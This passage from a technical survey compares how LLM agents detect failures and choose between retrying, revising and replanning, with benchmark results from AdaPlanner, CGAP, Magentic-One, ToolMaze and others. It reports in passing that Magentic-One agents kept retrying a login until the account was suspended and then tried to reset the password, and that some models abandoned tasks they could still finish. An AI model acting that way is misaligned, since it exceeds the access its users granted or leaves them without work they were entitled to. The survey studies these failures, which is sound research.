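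In the paper's example, a traveller wants to go from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois and back. The agent finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so it considers other transport within the same subtask, without changing the accommodation search. That is enough if the traveller can take a train or a car instead. On the conference trip, however, the flight and the hotel could belong to the same batch. The agent might find no suitable flight left, mark that subtask as failed, and still book a non-refundable room for Wednesday before reconsidering the global plan.

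The experiments don't show how often this delay matters. On 120 tasks from TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark with budgets and other constraints, TDP with DeepSeek-V3.2 delivered an itinerary 97% of the time, but only one itinerary met every constraint. None of the three comparison methods did better. TDP's clearest advantage was on two other benchmarks, where it produced 70–82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act, which changes the global plan when something goes wrong.

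### Responding to fixed conditions

*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) uses code to detect when a plan has failed. The model writes its plan as a short Python program, and each subtask ends with an assertion about what should now be true. For example, one task is to put clean lettuce on the dining table in a simulated house. After the pickup step, the assertion tests whether the agent is holding the lettuce.

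As long as the assertions hold, the agent keeps its plan. The program may still ask the model to extract a detail from an observation, such as the number that identifies the lettuce, for use in later steps. Sun and colleagues call this "in-plan refinement", although it supplies a missing value without changing the steps.

A failed assertion leads to "out-of-plan refinement":

1. The program stops and reports where the agent is, what it is holding, and its last three interactions with the environment.
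2. The model uses this report to write a new version of the whole plan.
3. The model compares the old and new versions and picks the step at which to resume.
4. The program continues from that step, with the values it saved earlier still available.

In the lettuce example, the agent tries to wash the lettuce without going to a sink. The new plan adds the trip to the sink, and the agent resumes at step 3 instead of searching the house again. Revising one subtask would have been enough, but AdaPlanner can only fill in a blank or rewrite the whole plan.

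With GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner completed 81% of 134 household tasks, compared with 48% for ReAct and 53% for Reflexion. Success also rose with each round of out-of-plan refinement. But much of the result depends on writing plans as code, since success fell to 46% when Sun and colleagues wrote them in ordinary language.

The conditions themselves can be wrong. Sun and colleagues gave the model a sample plan to imitate for each type of task. In the sample for examining a bowl, the assertion tests whether the agent has found a pen. A plan that copied this error could continue even if the agent hadn't found a bowl.

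*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision between a model and a program. Its system, CGAP, turns the descriptions of the agent's tools into preconditions and effects similar to those in STRIPS. A model translates the user's request into goals, and a search program finds the shortest plan that reaches them. Because nobody knows in advance what the tools will return, the plan tracks only whether a value is available. It can record that the agent has a latitude, but not which city the latitude belongs to.

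Suppose a user wants Monday's weather in Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's weather in Nice. The search program returns a plan with one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The agent actually needs to look up two cities and two dates. At each step, the model chooses one of three responses:

- *Execute* the next step in the plan.
- *Refine* the plan by putting up to four supporting steps in front of what remains.
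- *Stop*, and either ask the user for clarification or report what it can't do.

Here the model refines the plan twice, adding a lookup for Nice and another for Tuesday. A program accepts an addition only if it can help supply something an unfinished goal needs and doesn't break the rest of the plan. The program can't check whether the addition is useful, so it would also accept a second lookup for Paris.

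The search program runs again to replan if the remaining plan stops working, a tool call fails, a call doesn't return a required output, or the verifier rejects a result. The model can't choose to replan. The verifier applies fixed tests and then has a model compare the call with the user's request. If that model can't tell whether the result is right, the goal stays unfinished.

Across four benchmarks and three models, CGAP beat a standard tool-calling agent by 5.1 to 28.9 points. Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the search program with a model that wrote the plans, leaving everything else unchanged. Scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points with the small open model gpt-oss-20b, but by at most 4.8 with GPT-5 mini. Removing the verifier lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 1.6 to 2.7 points. None of these tests varied the conditions that trigger a new search, so they don't show whether CGAP replans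 at the right moments.

### Counting failures

A single failure often means little, since websites time out and an agent may need several tries to find the right page. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, therefore give their agents some time to recover before the plan changes. An Orchestrator model directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. In every round, the Orchestrator answers five questions:

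- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or not making progress, a counter goes up by one. When the counter exceeds two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong and what it has learned. It updates a list of facts and guesses, revises the plan, and has all the agents clear their contexts before work resumes.

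A program keeps the count, but it counts the model's own verdicts. If the Orchestrator mistakes a tenth fruitless search for progress, the count doesn't increase. This problem affects VERIMAP less because it counts failed tests, and a program runs many of them.

Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o look for patterns in Magentic-One's logs. The most common problem, even with the counter in place, was that agents persisted with unproductive actions. They also replaced the Orchestrator with a simple one that only chose which agent acted next. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web browsing, file reading and other tools. Besides the counter, the replacement lacked a plan, a list of facts and instructions for the other agents, so the counter's contribution remains unknown.

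Counting also assumes that failed attempts do no harm. During development, a wrong setting prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) adapts the system to work with a person. In each round, the Orchestrator directly judges whether the plan needs replacing. If it does, the Orchestrator writes a new one, which the user has to approve. The system still uses a count for one kind of local problem, giving the coding agent up to three attempts to correct code that produces an error.

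How often Magentic-UI replans depends partly on how easily it can detect failure. It replanned in 52.9% of tasks on WebGames, a set of browser puzzles that display a password when the agent succeeds, which was close to its failure rate. Mozannar and colleagues explain that the agent keeps going until it gets the password, whereas on GAIA it has to decide for itself when it has finished.

The Orchestrator can also pass a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues based this rule on informal use of the system because they had no data on when an interruption is justified.

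They then tested it on 162 GAIA tasks with a simulated user, a second model that had a human-written solution and could give hints. Success rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the system asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The gain can't all be attributed to the questions, because the simulated user also commented on the plan at the start and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

### The trip incidents under each rule

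None of these papers compares different kinds of rule in an otherwise identical agent, but the trip example can at least show where each kind is likely to fail. In the table, the fixed condition is an assertion at the end of each subtask, and the agent replans if the assertion fails, as in AdaPlanner. Under the count rule, the agent replans after three stalled rounds, as in Magentic-One.

| Incident and suitable response | Model's judgement | Fixed condition | Count of failures |
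|---|---|---|---|
| The booking service times out: retry | Can retry, but may not know when to stop | Replans after one failure | Retries, and replans if the service stays down |
| The airline cancels the flight, but a later one lands at 13:30: revise | Can revise if it sees the notice | Misses the change if the flight's assertion has already run | Misses the change while the other bookings go well |
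| No flight arrives before Thursday noon: request replanning | May keep searching or settle for Thursday | Replans if the assertion includes the arrival time | Replans after three stalled rounds |
| The hotel confirms the wrong week: repair | Misses the error if it reads no further than "confirmed" | Catches the error if the assertion compares dates | Misses the error because a booking looks like progress |

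The timeout shows that replanning can have the same effect as retrying. In CGAP, a failed call starts a new search. If the agent has learned nothing from the failure, the search will normally return the same plan, and the agent will try to book again. As with any retry, it should look up its existing reservations first.

After the cancellation, the timing of the check matters more than what it tests. AdaPlanner runs the flight's assertion when the flight subtask ends. If the airline cancels an hour later, the assertions for the hotel and the museum can all pass. Checking a kernel would catch the change because a kernel includes earlier results that the remaining steps still need. Once a check has found the problem, a model can make a smaller change than AdaPlanner, which would rewrite the whole plan. For example, a model can keep the museum visit because a 13:30 arrival doesn't affect it.

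When only the Thursday flight is left, each rule depends on whether someone included the arrival time in the goal. CGAP's plan tracks whether a flight is available, not when it lands, so the Thursday flight could satisfy every precondition. Only the verifier could catch the problem, and only after the agent had bought the ticket.

If there is no night train either, the agent should ask the researcher. CGAP is useful here because its search program distinguishes "no plan exists" from "the search ran out of budget", a distinction Yuan and colleagues want agents to make. But the program can conclude that no plan exists only within its own description of the tools, which doesn't include arrival times. Magentic-One handles the situation worse, because it gives its best guess when it reaches its limit on time or attempts. A guess may be acceptable for a quiz question, but not for a decision that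 belongs to the researcher.

A correct verdict isn't enough to fix a hotel booking for the wrong week. If CGAP's verifier detects the wrong date and rejects the booking, the search program plans another one, since the researcher still needs a room. It wouldn't plan a cancellation, because that isn't one of the user's goals, so the researcher could end up with two rooms. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't undo a wrong action.

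Magentic-UI tries to prevent such mistakes. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user to approve actions that are always irreversible, carries out those that never are without asking, and uses a model to judge the rest. The researcher could then spot the wrong date before the agent pays.

Since the rules fail in different cases, an agent can use an assertion to compare the dates, a counter to limit the retries, and a model to decide how much of the plan has to change.

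### When the cause lies in a finished subtask

These rules all work worst when the error comes from work the agent considers done, as with the earlier example of the agent that miscopied the flight's arrival date into its notes as 17 March, then used those notes to book the hotel and the museum.

In TDP, the agent may have no way to see the contradiction. Each subtask receives the results of the subtasks it depends on, but not the full record of how the agent obtained them. This keeps irrelevant details out of the prompt, but it can also leave out the evidence of a mistake. If the flight subtask passes on the wrong date, the agent has nothing to compare it with when booking the hotel. The hotel's confirmation will match the wrong date, and the Supervisor may mark the booking as complete.

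Between batches, the Supervisor receives the whole history, so it might find the error then. But its instructions allow it to reword only unfinished subtasks, and they forbid new subtasks that resemble existing ones, including completed ones. It could correct the date for the train and add a subtask to cancel the hotel room, but a new subtask to book a hotel would break the rule because it would closely resemble the finished one. The same problem arises if the airline cancels a flight after the flight subtask has ended, so TDP's local revision suits a cancellation only while that subtask is active.

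AdaPlanner can return to an earlier step, but it has to pick the right one. Its error report covers only the last three interactions, which may not include the mistake. If the agent resumes at the hotel step, the program still has 17 March saved and will book the wrong week again. If it goes back to the flight step, it will correct the date but may buy a second ticket. Repeating a step in a simulated house takes a little time, but on a booking site the agent needs to correct the saved date without buying the ticket again.

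Magentic-One's counter doesn't detect the error, because each wrong booking looks like progress. If something else causes a stall, the Orchestrator reviews its list of facts and may correct the date. If the Orchestrator misses the error, the wrong date stays on the list, and clearing the other agents' contexts may remove the flight confirmation that would have revealed it.

CGAP makes the original mistake less likely. For each value it sends to a tool, the model has to point to a source, such as a passage in the user's message or a field in an earlier response, instead of writing the value itself. A program then copies or converts the value. The hotel's check-in date would therefore come directly from the flight confirmation. Without this requirement, gpt-oss-20b's scores on the four benchmarks fell by 3.6 to 5.4 points. But the model can still point to the wrong source, and once the verifier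 has accepted a result, a new search treats that goal as achieved.

In a study of Magentic-UI with 12 users, four asked to be able to change a completed step and run the task again from there. In the trip example, even that would repeat too much, since the flight is correct. The agent has to find every result that used the wrong date and redo only those. TDP's graph already records the dependencies between subtasks, so a program could follow them from the flight to the hotel and the museum.

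## When revising a plan is better than replacing it

If an airline cancels a researcher's flight, the agent planning the trip can book another flight and keep the rest of the plan, or it can plan the whole trip again. Revising can take less work because most of the plan already exists, but keeping the other bookings limits the agent's options. A new plan might be easier to find or give the researcher a better trip.

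Researchers first studied this question in classical planning, the kind that STRIPS did, before LLM agents existed. Many classical plans have only one level, so revising such a plan means changing some steps and keeping the rest.

### The cost of keeping old steps

Nebel and Koehler (1995) showed in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, having an old plan doesn't make it easier to find a new one. An empty plan counts as an old plan, so a method that could quickly adapt any plan could also quickly solve any planning problem by starting from the empty plan.

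Requiring the old and new problems to be similar doesn't make adapting a plan much easier. Suppose a method could quickly adapt a plan whenever the goal gained a single condition. A program could then start with an empty goal and add conditions one at a time, adapting the plan after each, until it had a plan for the full goal. So if the full problem is hard, at least one of those adaptations must be hard too.

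Adapting a plan can even be harder than planning afresh if the program has to keep as many of the old steps as possible. Nebel and Koehler constructed problems for which a program can always find some plan quickly, but finding out how many old steps can stay is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The extra difficulty comes from choosing what to keep. An itinerary with ten bookings has 1,024 possible sets of bookings to preserve, and the agent may have to rule out many of them before it can be sure it has kept the most. It also can't generally avoid the difficulty by first working out the largest reusable part and then planning the rest, because finding that part can be as hard as planning itself.

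Their experiments included SPA, a program that adapts old plans, on problems about stacking blocks. When the old problem differed enough from the new one, adapting the plan sometimes took more than five times as long as writing a new one. (They ran SPA without the special guidance it offers for such problems.)

Hanks and Weld, in *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, the paper that introduced SPA, estimate where the break-even point lies. A planner that chooses among *b* options at each of *n* steps may have to search *b*ⁿ possibilities. A program that adapts an old plan has one more option each time, which is to undo an earlier decision, but it needs only *k* changes. Adapting is therefore likely to be faster when

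(*b* + 1)ᵏ < *b*ⁿ

If a plan has ten steps with three options for each, planning from scratch means searching up to 59,049 possibilities. Adapting the old plan means searching 16,384 if it needs seven changes and 65,536 if it needs eight. Replacing a step takes two changes, one to remove it and one to add another, so adapting requires less searching than starting over if three of the ten steps are wrong and slightly more if four are. Hanks and Weld give a rule of thumb of about 40% but warn readers to take it loosely.

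### Plan stability

These results concern how much computation it takes to find a plan. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) also studied how much of the old plan survives. They measured plan stability, the similarity between a plan and its replacement, by comparing the actions in the two. Their program for revising plans kept more of the old plan than planning from scratch did, and could also be faster.

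Revision kept plans much more stable than replanning did. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) quotes results from one set of tests in which revision changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%. Sometimes only 15–20% of the original plan survived replanning.

These findings don't contradict Nebel and Koehler's worst-case result, which shows that reuse doesn't help on some problems but not that such problems are common. On the problems that Fox and colleagues tested, the old plan was usually a good starting point. Their program also didn't have to prove that it had kept as much of the old plan as possible, the requirement that can make revision harder than planning from scratch.

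The two papers also use different criteria. Nebel and Koehler themselves conclude that keeping the most steps makes sense only when dropping a planned step causes a problem of its own. On the conference trip, it often does. The researcher would rather let the agent compute for an extra minute than pay a cancellation fee or tell a colleague that dinner has moved to another night.

### A threshold for replanning

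Tewari, who works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, combines these costs in a formula. The derivation is useful because readers can check it themselves, but the paper reports no experiments with deployed agents, so it isn't evidence of how agents behave.

Suppose that something breaks part of a plan, and let V be the value of finishing the task with the best plan now available. Revising may lead to a somewhat worse result than that plan would give, and both responses cost something to carry out:

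value of revising = V − c_R(d) − Δ(d) − σnδ_R(d)

value of replanning = V − c_P − σnδ_P

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of revising over replanning:

advantage = c_P − c_R(d) − Δ(d) + σn[δ_P − δ_R(d)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of steps left in the plan |
| d | The share of those steps that the problem affects, from 0 to 1 |
| c_P | The cost of making a new plan, such as computing time and delay |
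| c_R(d) | The cost of revising the old plan |
| Δ(d) | How much worse the result of the revised plan is than that of the best new plan |
| δ_P | The number of steps that replanning adds or removes, divided by n |
| δ_R(d) | The number of steps that revision adds or removes, divided by n |
| σ | The cost of each added or removed step to the people and agents that rely on the plan |

Tewari assumes that c_R, Δ and δ_R all start at zero and rise as the damage *d* spreads, and that revising never changes the plan more than replanning does. Tewari also assumes that when the damage reaches every step, revising costs at least as much as replanning once its worse result is counted. Under these assumptions, revising is better when the damage is slight, and its advantage shrinks as *d* grows. The advantage can reach zero at only one value of *d*, the threshold above which the agent should replan instead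 of revising.

Take a plan with ten steps left, where c_P = 4, c_R = 3d, Δ = 5d, δ_P = 0.7 and δ_R = 0.5d. If nobody else relies on the plan, σ is zero and

advantage = 4 − 3d − 5d = 4 − 8d

This is zero at d = 0.5, so the agent should replan once the problem affects more than half of the remaining steps. Now suppose that each added or removed step costs someone 0.2:

advantage = 4 − 8d + 0.2 × 10 × (0.7 − 0.5d) = 5.4 − 9d

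The threshold rises to 0.6 because replanning now has to make up for the trouble it causes other people. The damage and the effort of planning are unchanged. At σ = 2, the threshold reaches 1, and for any larger σ, revising is better than replanning even if every step is damaged.

A third option is what Tewari calls abandoning the goal, which includes passing the problem to a person. If abandoning the goal is worth more than a new plan, the agent should never replan. It should revise the plan when the damage is small, and otherwise stop and ask a person.

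For the researcher's trip, σ covers burdens such as cancellation fees and disruption to other people's arrangements. Using a single value for every step is a rough approximation, since moving a free museum slot costs much less than cancelling a non-refundable room. The choice between revising and replanning doesn't depend on work that both require equally. For example, the researcher may have to approve every new itinerary, however small the change.

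### How far the damage spreads

The agent has to estimate *d* to use the threshold. Tewari counts the broken steps and every later step that depends on them, directly or through other steps. In the trip's global plan, the hotel and the museum depend on the flight, but the train home does not. Losing the flight affects three of the four bookings, so *d* = 0.75.

That count is right if no flight arrives before Thursday noon, since the flight, the hotel and the museum all have to change. It is too high if a later flight on Wednesday lands at 13:30, because then only the flight has to change. Tewari acknowledges that the count is an upper limit whenever a broken step has a substitute with the same effects. The agent should therefore look for a substitute before it decides how bad the damage is. It can check whether the substitute is good enough by using a kernel, which lists the facts the remaining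 steps need.

The shape of the plan matters too. If one step breaks at random, the average number of affected steps is

1 + R/n

where R is the number of pairs of steps in which one depends on the other. In a chain of ten steps, every step depends on all the earlier ones. That makes 45 pairs, and a single broken step affects 5.5 steps on average. If the same ten steps form two independent chains of five, there are only 20 pairs, and the average falls to 3.

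With the numbers from the earlier example, this is enough to change the best response:

| Plan | Average share affected | Advantage of revising, σ = 0 | Advantage of revising, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of ten steps | 0.55 | −0.4 (replan) | 0.45 (revise) |
| Two chains of five steps | 0.30 | 1.6 (revise) | 2.7 (revise) |

An agent that knows which step broke can do better than rely on the average. In the single chain, a fault in the first step affects all ten steps, while a fault in the last affects only one. When σ is zero, the agent should replan if the fault is in one of the first five steps and revise if it is in one of the last four. (For the sixth, the two responses are equally good.)

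Finding the broken step also takes effort. By the same figures, an agent that doesn't know where the fault is in the single chain does best to replan every time. If it finds the fault before choosing, it gains 0.8 on average, so the search is worthwhile if it takes less than a fifth of the effort of making a new plan. With two chains, revising is at least as good as replanning wherever the fault is, so finding it wouldn't change the decision. Tewari proves more generally that measuring the damage has value only if the result could change the agent's choice.

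This gives designers a reason to avoid unnecessary dependencies. If an agent picks a hotel because it is next door to a museum, a change to the museum visit may also affect the hotel. Booking the hotel after the museum just because it comes later in the agent's list doesn't create that dependency.

### When a new plan costs almost nothing

Classical planners could take a long time to find a plan, which was a good reason to keep an old one. A language model can write a new plan in one call. If c_P falls to zero in the example and nobody relies on the plan, the advantage of revising becomes −8d, which is negative for any damage, so the agent should replan after every disturbance.

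With σ at 0.2, the advantage is 1.4 − 9d, and the threshold is about 0.16. An agent with ten steps left should revise if the problem affects one of them and replan if it affects two. When making a new plan takes no extra resources, the only reason in the model to keep a worse one is that changing it would burden other people or agents. This matters little when GoalAct answers a legal question, rewriting its plan at every step, but much more when an agent has already booked a hotel.

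Tewari concludes that designers should explicitly penalize an agent for each step it changes. Otherwise the agent may make a series of new plans, each slightly better for its own objective, while burdening the people who have to keep up with them.

A small revision by a language model can use almost no compute. If it also doesn't make the result worse, revising a slightly damaged plan is as good as replacing it, even when σ is zero.

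A plan that is easy to produce may also fail. Suppose one new plan in ten fails, each failure adds a penalty of 10, and revision always works. Replanning then carries an average penalty of 1, so in the original example with σ at zero, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625. An agent with a weak planner should therefore keep a working part of its plan for longer.

For repeated disruptions, Tewari's model assumes that every revision makes the plan a little harder to work with, which the paper calls "patch debt". After enough revisions, this burden can outweigh the benefit of revising, and the agent should replan even if the latest problem is minor. The assumption seems plausible for an itinerary with four rebooked flights, but a good revision can also simplify a plan. Tewari's numerical checks found no errors in the mathematics, but they can't show whether revisions make real plans harder to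 work with.

### Travel plans after a disruption

Yuan and colleagues provide some of the evidence that the model lacks. They gave three methods the same accepted itineraries and made parts of them unavailable. Five hundred cases had a single disruption. A valid new itinerary existed in 375 of these, and in the other 125 the method had to detect that the traveller's required hotel was unavailable. Another 200 cases, all solvable, had two or three simultaneous disruptions to flights, hotels or attractions.

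The methods differ in how they use the old itinerary:

- *Full replanning* ignores it. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements in one call, and Z3, a program that solves sets of constraints, looks for an itinerary that meets them.
- *Hierarchical revision* starts with the part that failed. The program, IPyHOPPER, arranges the itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks and looks for a different way to carry out the smallest task that contains the failure. If that doesn't work, it moves up to a larger task. It doesn't use a language model.
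- *Local editing* has a language model add, replace or delete items in the existing itinerary. It gets two rounds of planning for a single disruption, three for two and four for three.

IPyHOPPER, one of the methods in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), suits an agent with a global and a local plan because the agent doesn't have to choose the scope of the change in advance. IPyHOPPER effectively starts by revising the plan, and ends up replanning if it moves far enough up the task hierarchy.

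The table shows results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. The numbers of changes and the shares kept cover only the itineraries that each method fixed.

| | Full replanning | Hierarchical revision | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Success, two or three disruptions | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes, one disruption | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
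| Changes, two or three disruptions | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of plan kept, one disruption | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Share of plan kept, two or three disruptions | 57% | 87% | 86% |
| Tokens per case, one disruption | 1,369 | 0 | 23,469 |
| Tokens per case, two or three disruptions | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |

With one disruption, full replanning and hierarchical revision were nearly tied, at 485 and 484 successes out of 500, but replanning changed more than six parts of the itinerary for every one that revision changed. On the 346 cases that both methods fixed, replanning made 6.8 changes on average and revision made 1.0, so the gap isn't caused by the methods solving different cases. Revision is clearly better for a traveller who has already paid for the bookings.

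With two or three disruptions, full replanning fixed eight more itineraries out of 200 than hierarchical revision, but made about seven more changes to each. This advantage depended on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash, full replanning succeeded in only 85.5% and 84.0% of these cases, less often than hierarchical revision. That fits the point about weak planners, although Yuan and colleagues didn't set out to test Tewari's model.

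Local editing did worst with Gemini. It fixed 46 of the 50 itineraries that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of the 50 that had also lost an attraction. It also used 17 to 42 times as many tokens as full replanning, so finding a small change to a plan can take a lot of computation. This goes against Tewari's assumption that the effort of revising approaches zero as the damage does. An agent using this method would save the traveller some rebooking without reducing computation.

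An agent can try revision first and replan only if that fails. Judging by the counts Yuan and colleagues report, hierarchical revision and full replanning with Gemini often failed on different cases. At least one of the two methods fixed 373 of the 375 solvable itineraries with a single disruption, and 197 of the 200 with more. An agent that combined them this way could therefore have fixed up to 98.5% of the itineraries with more than one disruption, compared with 93.0% for replanning alone. It would have made about 2.8 changes per fixed itinerary instead of 9.1.

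To get this result, the agent would have to know when its revision had failed, which a separate set of checks detected in the benchmark. The agent would also have to know when to stop trying. Hierarchical revision took a median of 2.3 seconds on the harder cases, but in 12 of them it ran to the five-minute limit.

Other features of the benchmark limit what it shows about revising and replanning in general. The full replanner had no instruction to keep the old bookings, so it may have changed many of them unnecessarily. A replanner that preferred the existing hotel when it was still suitable would probably have kept more bookings. The methods also differed in the feedback they received, the options they considered and the time they had, so Yuan and colleagues caution against attributing the differences in results to the choice of strategy alone. The groups with two and three disruptions used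 different itineraries, so the drop from 46 to 19 may not be entirely due to the third disruption.

Most importantly for self-verification, every method received a list of the disruptions. None had to detect that a flight was gone or determine whether a faulty booking came from an earlier mistake. The agents also didn't choose between strategies, because each method always applied its own. The results therefore show how well each strategy works after a correct diagnosis. In practice, agents also have to make the diagnosis, and they can err by persisting with a broken plan or discarding a good one.

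### Replanning with new information

An agent booking travel still has a good idea of how flights and hotels work when it learns of a cancellation, but an agent on an unfamiliar website may find that its whole plan was a guess. Trying that first plan can provide the information needed for a better one.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested this on 104 tasks on live websites, mainly with the small model GPT-5 nano. The model first wrote a list of subgoals, either in plain language or in PDDL, a formal planning language that specifies preconditions and effects. It then attempted them one by one, and a judge model checked each result. If a subgoal still failed after several attempts, the agent could replan once.

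To replan, the agent first decided whether it could salvage the old plan. If so, it kept its finished work and wrote new subgoals for the remaining work; otherwise, it started again. Aghzal and colleagues call the first option a "local adjustment", but both options can change the list of subgoals, so both count as replanning.

They compared the plans with subgoals based on experts' annotations of each task. After replanning, the match was worse:

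| | Plain language, before | Plain language, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subgoals with an exact match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human subgoals missing from the agent's plan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent's subgoals with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Yet the agent completed a larger share of the new subgoals and succeeded on more tasks. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that plans made after exploring a site are easier to carry out. For example, a person might write "filter by price" because most shops have such a filter. An agent that has seen the page and found no filter can plan to sort the list instead, which suits the site better even though it matches the human plan less closely.

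The worse match to human plans may come partly from how the agent replans. When it judges a plan salvageable, it is instructed to list only the remaining steps. If the comparison used this shorter list, it would count the finished steps as missing, which could explain some of the rise from 2.2% to 14.5% in the PDDL plans. Either way, resemblance to a human plan is a poor measure of whether replanning was worthwhile.

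The higher success rate is better evidence, but it doesn't isolate the value of the new plan. An agent that replans also gets more attempts, and the study didn't compare it with an agent that made the same number of extra attempts using its old plan. The judge model was also imperfect, and when Aghzal and colleagues checked samples of 50 by hand, they agreed with it on 82% of subgoals and 86% of final results. The benefit varied between models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning.

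In one of the study's examples, the agent has to find deals for the Great Escape amusement park on the website of its owner, Six Flags. The plan is to open the deals section, select the park and read the offers. The agent gets stuck on the second subgoal, failing three times in the same way to select the park from a drop-down menu. A new global plan that still relied on the menu would fail too. The human plan avoids the problem by going to the park's own page. The agent could also have tried this as a revision, since it is another way to select the park.

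Difficulties like this seem to have been common. Even with the human plans, the agent completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of them and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks. Most of these failures probably had little to do with how the plan divided the task, so the agent needed a different way to carry out a subgoal more than it needed new subgoals.

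## Wrong responses: persisting too long and replanning too often

An agent can be right that something has gone wrong and still choose the wrong response. One error is to persist too long, which means continuing, retrying or revising a plan that can no longer reach the goal. The opposite error is needless replanning, in which the agent discards a plan that would still work, perhaps after a small revision. (Discarding a workable plan can be sensible if the new one is enough better to make up for the disruption, as in Tewari's formula.)

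Suppose an airline has permanently shut down its booking service. An agent reads the error message, concludes that it has no ticket, and tries the same service forty more times. Another agent notices that an airline has cancelled a flight, but then replans the whole trip and cancels the hotel, even though a later flight would have fitted the old plan. Both agents judged what had happened correctly, so a more accurate check wouldn't have helped them.

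Agents also give up on tasks they could still complete. This is an extreme form of needless replanning, since the agent discards a workable plan and does not replace it.

### Recovering from tool failures

Zhu and colleagues built the ToolMaze benchmark to test how agents respond when a tool fails. It has 400 base tasks that draw on 270 simulated tools, such as currency converters and flight-booking services. Each task has one version without a fault and four with faults, one for each combination of explicit or silent and temporary or permanent. A tool with an explicit fault might return "Service Temporarily Unavailable" if the fault is temporary, or "Tool Permanently Removed" if it is permanent. A tool with a silent fault might return a negative price or the weather for the wrong city. Temporary faults affect only the first call to a tool, so a retry is enough.

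After a permanent fault, the right response depends on the task. The tasks form four groups of 100:

- *No alternative*: the agent should stop and report the problem.
- *Simple substitute*: the agent can replace the failed tool with an equivalent.
- *Different route*: the agent has to switch to another sequence of several tools.
- *Several choices*: the task is longer and contains more than one of these alternatives.

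Nine models attempted the tasks, with a limit of 25 steps. Zhu and colleagues counted a recovery when an agent that met the fault retried successfully, found another route, or stopped for a good reason. They used an ordinary prompt and one that warned of tool failures, told the agent to check whether outputs made sense, and told it to stop if no approach could work. With the warning, the average recovery rates were:

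| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 81.44% | 38.12% |
| **Silent** | 27.69% | 17.58% |

Silent faults lowered recovery by an average of 37.15 points (53.75 for temporary faults and 20.54 for permanent ones). The drop for permanent faults is smaller partly because recovery from them was already low. An agent that fails to recover from a silent fault may never have noticed it, so explicit faults are better evidence about how agents choose a response.

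Explicit faults always give the agent an error message, which usually indicates whether the problem is temporary. Yet recovery from these faults was 43 points lower when they were permanent. Some of this gap comes from choosing the wrong response, but permanent faults also take more work to recover from. An agent could get past every temporary fault by repeating each failed call once, without considering what kind of fault it was. After a permanent fault, it has to stop retrying, find another approach and carry it out.

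The results for separate groups help to distinguish these difficulties. The table gives recovery rates from explicit faults for two of the models, with the warning in the prompt:

| Task group | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, temporary | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, permanent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, temporary | Claude Sonnet 4.6, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 96.8% | 44.8% | 92.6% | 25.8% |
| Simple substitute | 88.3% | 72.6% | 90.3% | 61.1% |
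| Different route | 95.0% | 41.0% | 98.0% | 35.0% |
| Several choices | 81.5% | 33.2% | 81.5% | 33.9% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gap between temporary and permanent faults is 16 points when a simple substitute exists and 54 when the agent needs a different route. The agent has to decide to abandon the failed tool in both cases, so much of the larger gap probably comes from the difficulty of finding and completing the longer route.

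Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *PlanBench-XL*, a benchmark of 327 retail tasks in which agents had to search for suitable tools among 1,665. The benchmark can disable tools but always leaves at least one working route. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks with nothing disabled, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.36% when the remaining route was the longest.

The tasks with no alternative give the clearest evidence of a bad choice, because stopping takes no skill once the agent has decided to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from only about a quarter of the explicit permanent faults in these tasks. In one ToolMaze example with a silent fault, a model recognised that a tool's output was corrupt but still went on to the next tool, even though the plan could no longer succeed.

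GPT-5.5 may have made the opposite error by giving up too early. With the warning, it recovered from 85.7% of explicit permanent faults when no alternative existed, but from only 5.2% when it needed a different route. These results would fit a model that stops whenever a tool fails permanently, even if another route exists. Without the warning, it recovered from 11.1% of the faults that required a different route, so the warning's instruction to stop may have made it give up more readily.

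On tasks with no alternative, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's recovery from explicit temporary faults from 43.8% to 92.6%. Without it, the model often failed to recover even though one retry would have been enough. *ComplexMCP* (2026), another benchmark of tool use, also found that models tend to abandon tasks after temporary errors.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated a recovery cost for each run that met a fault:

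recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed / calls made) if the task succeeds, and 1 if it fails

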